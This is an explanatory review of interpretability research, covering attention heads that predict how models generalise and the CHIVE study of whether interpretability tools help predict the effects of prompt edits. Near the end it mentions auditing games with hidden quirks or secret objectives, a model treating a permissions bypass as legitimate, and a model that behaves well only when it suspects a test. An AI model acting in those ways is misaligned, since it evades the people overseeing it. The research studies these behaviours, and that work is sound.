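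The presence of hierarchical heads still helped predict behaviour. Among models with more than one layer, the team took each combination of depth and weight decay that produced a wide range of behaviour and compared the models that had hierarchical heads with those that didn't. In every comparison, the median accuracy of the models without these heads was at or below the bottom quartile of the models with them. This is the more convincing result because the models in each comparison had the same depth and weight decay and almost the same accuracy on familiar data.

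### Forming English questions

In the other setting, 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, turned statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to front the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). In the familiar sentences, both rules move the same word. In a new sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule moves "doesn't" and the hierarchical rule moves "does".

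Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three of the six layers that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model began its question. A head had to do this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar sentences. They found one or more such heads in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59, 76 per cent favoured the hierarchical rule on new sentences, and the heads were present in 85 per cent of all the models that favoured it. These percentages imply the following counts:

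| | Favour the hierarchical rule | Favour the linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the head | 45 | 14 |
| Models without it | 8 | 12 |

The prediction was therefore right for 57 of the 79 models, or 72 per cent. Guessing "hierarchical" for every model would have been right for 53, or 67 per cent, so the gain was modest. The association is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), and differences in training settings cannot explain it, because the models differed essentially only in their random seeds.

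### Ablations that weaken or strengthen the rule

To find out whether the hierarchical heads produce the behaviour they predict, the team made every head in a parenthesis model attend equally to all earlier tokens. This removes any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the model intact. They then tested the altered models on the new strings.

Ablating all heads at once made models with violation-detecting heads less accurate, as one would expect if those heads help to apply the nesting rule, but it made models with sign-matching heads more accurate. The two types of head had predicted the nesting rule about equally well, even though the first supported the rule and the second suppressed it. Ablating every head together cannot show which one was responsible, so the team also ablated heads one at a time. The effects were smaller but went in the same directions. Replacing each head's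 attention with its average pattern also gave similar results.

A pattern can predict an outcome that it works against if both have a common cause. Sandbags outside houses are a good sign that the street floods, even though they keep water out. Similarly, learning to represent nesting might lead a model both to apply the nesting rule and to develop sign-matching heads that interfere with it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the rule or a component that malfunctions on new strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made the heads more common.

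However, the team found this contrast only when they classified heads by their attention on the new strings. The predictions used attention on familiar strings. When the team classified heads by that attention instead, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on the new strings. The patterns behind the predictions therefore mostly came from heads that supported the nesting rule, so the experiment is weaker evidence against causal explanation than the contrast suggests.

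In the question task, ablating the predictive heads by making their attention uniform lowered the average probability of the hierarchical answer by only 0.007, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.020 to a rise of 0.004. All the models still had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. Here the heads seem to predict the rule without supporting or suppressing it, although other parts of the model may have compensated for the ablation.

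### Causal roles that change with the data

The same ablations show that testing a mechanism only on familiar inputs can be misleading. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar parenthesis strings by an average of just 0.6 per cent but had large effects on the new strings. Across models, its effects on accuracy for familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings would probably have concluded that the attention heads hardly mattered.

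Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. A simpler explanation may be that a head with uniform attention can still average over the string. If "(" is scored as +1 and ")" as −1, the average is zero exactly when the string has equal numbers of each. That is enough to classify every familiar string correctly but not to detect the wrong nesting in "())(". On either explanation, an ablation that changes nothing on familiar data is weak evidence that a component is unimportant on other data.

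Some heads also changed what they attended to. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 77 per cent were also hierarchical on the new ones. But 25 per cent of the sign-matching heads switched to consistently favouring violations on the new strings. A description of such a head based on familiar strings would have been accurate for those strings but would have predicted the opposite of its behaviour on the new ones.

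*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports a related problem with simplified copies of a model, which researchers make by reducing or clustering its internal representations. The copies generally matched the original less well on new kinds of data. They sometimes failed on new structures that the original handled, and sometimes generalised better than the original. An account that leaves out details can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a model generalises.

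These findings are relevant to the second premise of the extrapolation claim, that the same mechanism still operates under the new conditions. Because a component's role can change, researchers need to run interventions on the new kind of input or have some other reason to think that the role stays the same.

### Prediction as the aim

Li and colleagues defend their approach by taking the instrumentalist side of a long dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists believe that the entities in a good theory, such as quarks, exist and act as the theory describes. Instrumentalists think science aims only to predict what people can observe. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical structure as part of their own model of the network, and consider it good enough if they can predict the network's answers from its traces.

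They also draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Their predictions are about the computation and the algorithm. The claim "this model checks nesting" can be true even if the head that provided the evidence for it is not involved in the checking.

Other sciences use correlations in a similar way. Geneticists, for example, linked red hair to a difference in how well painkillers work. Interventions can also give misleading results. Editing a gene can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so experimenters may unintentionally select cells in which p53 does not work properly. Li and colleagues see no reason to expect that isolating a mechanism is easier in a neural network.

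Explaining a model by its algorithm rather than its parts still involves causal claims. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that looking for an algorithm is essentially the same as looking for causal mechanisms that people can understand. If a model checks nesting, then rearranging "(())" into "())(" should change its answer from true to false, which is a causal claim about the model as a whole. The heads are useful as evidence for that claim. The results therefore count against the view that everything a researcher measures must be a cause, but they are compatible with the view that good predictions depend on identifying the right algorithm.

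In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept that probes and steering can work well without an account of causes, but object that nothing guarantees they will keep working on new data. For safety-critical uses, they argue, people need to know why a method works and when it will stop working. A causal account states the assumptions behind a result, so researchers can check them before using a system.

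The link between hierarchical heads and the nesting rule is an association. It supports predictions about similar models, but could break if developers changed how they train models. For instance, if they rewarded models for having hierarchical heads, the heads might appear in models that had not learned the rule, just as pushing down a barometer's needle does not bring a storm. The link also depends on the type of model. Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, and all of them leaned towards the nesting rule. Standard LSTMs have no attention heads, so a search for hierarchical heads would not have identified any of these models.

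Intervention results are not guaranteed to generalise either. Joshi and colleagues accept that changing a model's refusal rate in one set of tests does not show that the effect extends to new attempts to defeat its safeguards. The low correlation between ablation effects on familiar and new strings illustrates this limit.

### From hundreds of models to one

The parenthesis study checked its predictions on many models whose answers to the new strings were available. A developer with one frontier model has no such group, so they could look for a pattern that suggests a certain rule but could not count how often models with that pattern follow the rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that single attention heads matter less in larger models and that relevant structure is harder to find when nobody knows which rules a model might have learned.

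It would also have been much easier to run the model on strings such as "())(", which anyone who knows the two rules can write. A few dozen of these would reveal more about the model's behaviour than its attention on familiar strings. Internal patterns become valuable when researchers cannot yet produce the new inputs, or do not know which inputs would separate the possible rules. In the second case, they would not know which pattern to look for either.

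Developers could instead look for regularities in small models and apply them to larger ones. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried this with image classifiers in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They compare their approach to medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to assess the risk of heart disease well before anyone knew the pathways involved. In medium-sized models, two measurements on familiar images predicted how well a linear probe on the model's features could learn new classes of object. One estimates how many dimensions the images of a class occupy, and the other falls when the model compresses a class too much. Low values of both predicted poor results.

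The researchers then examined 20 publicly available designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. For 14 of the designs, the measurements clearly favoured one set. Over nine collections of new images, that set was the right choice in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing the set with the higher accuracy on familiar images was right only 37 per cent of the time across all 20 designs.

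The measurements favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, which makes this result less impressive. The method also did worst on the two largest vision transformers, with one correct prediction out of nine for one and four out of nine for the other. Chou and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy was the best predictor for corrupted versions of familiar images. A regularity found in smaller models can therefore carry over to larger ones, but it may fail for the largest models or for another kind of shift.

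### How this differs from a probe benchmark

Like most of the probe comparisons, the parenthesis study uses observations of a model's internals without intervening. But it uses them to predict the model's own behaviour, whereas most of those comparisons predicted whether a text was harmful or had some other property. All 1,000 new parenthesis strings have the same correct label under the nesting rule, so a perfect detector of correct nesting would give the same output for every string and could not help predict which models accept them.

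A hypothesis about the algorithm also guided what the team measured. They expected a model that checks nesting to treat violations differently from other symbols, and defined hierarchical heads accordingly. Without the idea of nesting, nobody would have had a reason to separate violations from other symbols.

That does not prove the hypothesis was necessary for good predictions. Li and colleagues report that other statistics of attention on familiar data could predict the rule in held-out models, and they describe hierarchical heads as one instance of a broader signal. A classifier trained on such statistics might predict a model's behaviour without anyone understanding the algorithm, but it would need examples of models whose behaviour on the new data is already known. The nesting hypothesis let the researchers make a prediction before they had any such examples.

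## Whether interpretability tools help predict the effect of prompt edits

When a model gives a strange answer, its developer may want to know what in the prompt led to it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three interpretability tools help with this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They had a language model predict how edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, and its predictions were no better with the tools than without them.

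### Counterfactual simulatability

The test is based on counterfactual simulatability, the idea that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when its input changes. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. A reader would expect it to approve the same application with a higher income. If the model still rejects it, the explanation was misleading.

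The reader might have guessed correctly without any explanation, so the test needs a comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes it as two predictions:

prediction without the explanation = P(x, y, x′)

prediction with the explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, x′ is the changed input and e is the explanation. P is the predictor, which can be a person or another model. The explanation is useful if P correctly predicts the model's answer to x′ more often with e than without it. Researchers call this gain "uplift". An explanation can provide uplift without describing the model's internal parts, so simulatability tests only whether the explanation is useful.

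Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark of this kind, *ALMANACS*. They wrote yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as hiring decisions and power seeking, by filling the blanks in templates with different phrases. Some phrases appeared only in the test questions, which created a distribution shift. They avoided questions with objectively right answers, because an "explanation" that merely taught calculus would help predict any model that is good at calculus.

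Mills and colleagues tested whether explanations helped GPT-4 predict the answers of two models. For each test question, GPT-4 saw ten similar training questions with the model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that the model would say yes. The four kinds of explanation were similar questions that the model answered differently, the model's own written reasons, and two measures of how much each word mattered. None consistently improved the predictions. The average KL divergence between predicted and actual probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them for one model, and 0.08 without and 0.08 to 0.10 with them for the other. GPT-4 did predict better when given explanations known to be true, so it was able to use good explanations.

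### How CHIVE investigates a strange answer

Testing explanations on realistic behaviour requires many cases where we already know what changes the behaviour. Earlier researchers mostly created such cases by planting a hint in the prompt. Karvonen, Kantamneni, Marks and colleagues instead built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations.

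In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The computer picks "random" from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually claimed that the result would be between 2 and 9. CHIVE investigated the mistake in four steps:

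1. **Sample.** The pipeline ran Gemma 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30 per cent of the time. It also wrote a yes-or-no question for measuring the behaviour, in this case whether the response treats "max" as the upper limit of the result. For 26 of the 30 responses, the answer was yes.
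3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent edited the prompt in various ways, usually 10 to 15, and collected 30 new responses each time. Another model answered the same fixed question about every response.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the pipeline kept only investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10.

The most informative edit renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", which cut the number of responses with the error from 26 to 1. The table gives the results of this and other edits.

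| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed "offset" | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that names that suggest a range mislead Gemma. This is convincing, but the agent also took the last edit as evidence that Gemma was not avoiding criticism of the user's code, even though asking for bugs halved the error. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they used only the measured effects of edits as labels.

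They turned each investigation into up to four claims, each that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded anything in between. By these thresholds, the claim about renaming both parameters is true, and the claims about adding the comment and removing the rest of the script are false. The changes from renaming the parameters "upper" and "lower" (30 points) and asking for bugs (44 points) fall between the thresholds.

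The gap is useful because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 50 per cent, chance alone gives the difference between two batches of 30 a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The false claims are also hard to dismiss because each describes an edit that the agent thought worth testing.

Some behaviour has no cause that anyone could reasonably predict. For example, the protagonist's name in one story changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. The team therefore removed claims that gave vague mechanisms, described effects that did not reproduce, or relied on edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma and 1,497 of 4,041 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

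### Predicting with and without the tools

The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and one claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. The transcript-only baseline had no other information. In the other conditions, Opus could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Opus chose the passage and the question.
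- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one of which describes an activation vector in words while the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Opus could request descriptions at up to 32 tokens per call.
- A sparse autoencoder gave Opus written descriptions of the 15 most active latents at each of up to 32 tokens per call.

To check that the result did not depend on Opus, which had also run the investigations, the team repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. These are the AUROCs for the claims about Gemma:

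| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Accuracy did not improve either. Opus correctly judged 73 per cent of the true claims and 74 per cent of the false ones from the transcript alone, compared with 63 and 81 per cent with the NLA, so its overall accuracy went from about 73 per cent to about 72. On Qwen3-8B, too, no tool improved accuracy or AUROC over the transcript-only baseline.

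Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to find a setting where the tools would help. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. For short conversations, they gave Opus the NLA's description of every token at once, in case Opus had been choosing the wrong tokens. They also rewrote the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimise them overnight. None of these changes produced uplift, nor did restoring all the claims they had filtered out.

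The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning raised the transcript-only baseline's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.87, which left less room for improvement. But the tools didn't help even on the claims the baseline was unsure about, where its AUROC was only 0.78.

### Descriptions without the causal link

The predictors did take the tools into account. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus at first thought the surrounding code had prompted this answer, and gave a 25 per cent chance that Gemma would repeat it if shown the snippet alone. The NLA's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation throughout but nothing specific to the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. Opus raised its estimate to 72 per cent, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

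In another case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus therefore lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter from 56 to 32 per cent, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

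The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but a reader could typically see both in the transcript. The outputs rarely linked the two causally. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model search the NLA's descriptions for any explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 (0.6 per cent) of the 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversation, not just those that Opus had selected, raised this to 1.2 per cent.

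Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of the claims whose edit mattered and 30 per cent of those whose edit did not. The frequency of hints alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for Opus's predictions from the same transcripts. Adding the hints to those predictions changed the AUROC by 0.001, so the hints evidently contained almost no information that the predictions did not already reflect.

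The missing connection may also explain why the NLA lowered accuracy on true claims and raised it on false ones. In more than 80% of the cases where the NLA changed Opus's answer, Opus switched to saying that the edit would have no effect. At least once, Opus concluded this because the description of the crucial word contained no sign that the word mattered.

A smaller audit by Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found the same omission in two other NLAs. Sood asked models for their opinions with and without some pressure towards one option, such as a user's stated preference, then used a simple word-based classifier to try to recover three facts from the NLA's descriptions. On survey questions, the classifier identified the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of at least 0.81 in the cases where Sood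 could measure this. But its AUROC for detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer was only 0.58 to 0.60.

A linear probe on the same activations did better at the last task, by 0.06 to 0.28. Some relevant information was therefore in the activations but missing from the descriptions, or at least from their wording. This doesn't prove that the activations represented the causal link, because the probe may have detected that the model didn't strongly favor any answer to a question, which would make its answer easier to change.

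Sood also tested whether the way NLAs are trained could explain the omission. Adding a true sentence about whether the pressure had worked helped the second model rebuild the activations no more than adding its opposite did. Since training rewards accurate rebuilding, it would not have taught the first model to include such sentences.

Sood also found that a judge model missed a planted word, even though the word appeared in every description of a swayed answer and in no others. This is a reason for some caution about the 0.6 per cent figure. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed the statements their own judge flagged, but that review would not have revealed any statements the judge missed.

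### Why the tools had worked in auditing games

The team chose these tools because they had been useful in auditing games. In a typical auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and an investigator tries to discover it. Researchers score a tool by how much it improves the investigator's performance.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes one such model, which learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. One successful strategy for finding the word is to look at the marker that opens the model's turn for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. The secret word stands out among these because fine-tuning made it active at that marker.

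This strategy is of little use for the animation script. The words "max" and "min" are already visible, along with dozens of other features that might have caused the mistake, and a list of active concepts does not show which of them mattered. Success in an auditing game shows that a tool can reveal something out of place, which is a different and probably easier task than identifying the cause of a mistake.

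Tools might still help by suggesting explanations nobody had considered. In an example from the article that introduced NLAs in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original languages.

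Karvonen and colleagues doubted that the tool had been necessary. They described this case and three others from the same article to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked for five guesses each time. For each case, both models included the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. But Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have influenced what they included. Someone would also still have to find out which guess was right.

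### Training models to predict their own responses

The same investigations can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus. They also trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had run on itself, so that any improvement could not come from a stronger investigator.

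Both models improved substantially on new investigations. They also improved on conversations from Petri, an automated tool that puts models into risky situations, even though the training data contained no Petri conversations. On every set, their AUROCs were within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's when it read the same transcripts.

Another test, less similar to the training data, used planted hints, which were also absent from training. Some prompts included the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Others were exam questions with a cue, such as an answer attributed to a professor. The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's error rates, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

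| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

All four results improved, though by very different amounts. When a user's opinion had influenced Qwen3.5-397B's answer, the model still reported this in only 11 per cent of cases.

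A model might make these predictions by drawing on information about its own internal state that no outsider has, which researchers call privileged access. To test this, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted as well as the one the claims were about. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find privileged access in three kinds of task, including predicting the effects of removing part of the input. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the behaviour is so varied.

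If Llama can learn to predict Qwen's behaviour from records of that behaviour, the improvement does not require knowledge of Qwen's mechanisms. All the training labels came from inputs and outputs, yet what the models learned carried over to new sources of prompts and to planted hints. Behavioural evidence can therefore support some extrapolation when it includes the results of thousands of varied edits.

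Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. After training, Qwen3.5-397B was better at mentioning a hint only when the hint had mattered to its answer, and its accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. The trained models' explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made stronger models' predictions worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

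### Causal labels and read-only tools

CHIVE comes much closer to testing the extrapolation claim than the probe benchmarks do, because its labels record how the model's behaviour changed after an edit to the prompt. A tool that showed how Gemma uses parameter names should have made it easier to predict the effect of renaming them.

None of the predictors had a mechanistic explanation to work from. The tools describe what the activations seem to represent at particular tokens, but they do not trace which components use that information or how they turn it into an answer. The paper also states that its own explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation.

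The rules allowed predictors only to read activations, because someone who could change the prompt would simply run the experiment, and changing the activations might come close to running it. This excluded steering and the kind of transplant that Huang and colleagues used to predict errors. It also excluded a method from the Transformer Circuits Thread article, in which researchers edit an NLA's description, rebuild the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and use the difference to steer the model. The restriction is reasonable for a prediction test, but it rules out interventional evidence about the model's internals.

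Karvonen and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need to examine the network's weights or circuits. The tools may fail to extract information that is there, or the predictors may need better guidance in using them. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the model on the edited prompt.

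### Causal claims in system cards

The result matters in practice because Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. In a blog post that accompanied the paper in August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues discussed one such finding, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This describes what the model believed, but it is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it considered doing so illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and the tools had not helped with the causal claims that the team could check.

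The post recommends treating causal claims from tool outputs only as "suggestive evidence" and, ideally, verifying them by changing the prompt or the activations. It also recommends separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript, which most case studies in system cards do not do. The team still considers the tools valuable for detecting internal states, such as a model's suspicion that the conversation is a test. The post notes that the behaviour in system cards is often more sophisticated than a coding mistake, and that the model may represent it more clearly.

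In a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the post, Marks called the study a fair test that lowered confidence in the tools. Marks had thought they might help when the decisive feature was not obvious. For example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason, but when the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Another reader suggested that such habits may come directly from the training data, where lists often begin with the best item, so there may be little internal processing for a tool to detect.

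Marks did not think the study tested the strongest case for interpretability, because its labels came from edits that anyone with access to the model could run. Marks expects the tools to be most useful where such experiments are very difficult. For example, a model might refrain from killing someone only because it recognises that it is being tested, and it would be hard to build a scenario realistic enough to find out. Karvonen and colleagues accept that these cases matter most, but point out that nobody can check a tool's answers there, and they consider the tools' failure on simpler, checkable cases a bad sign.
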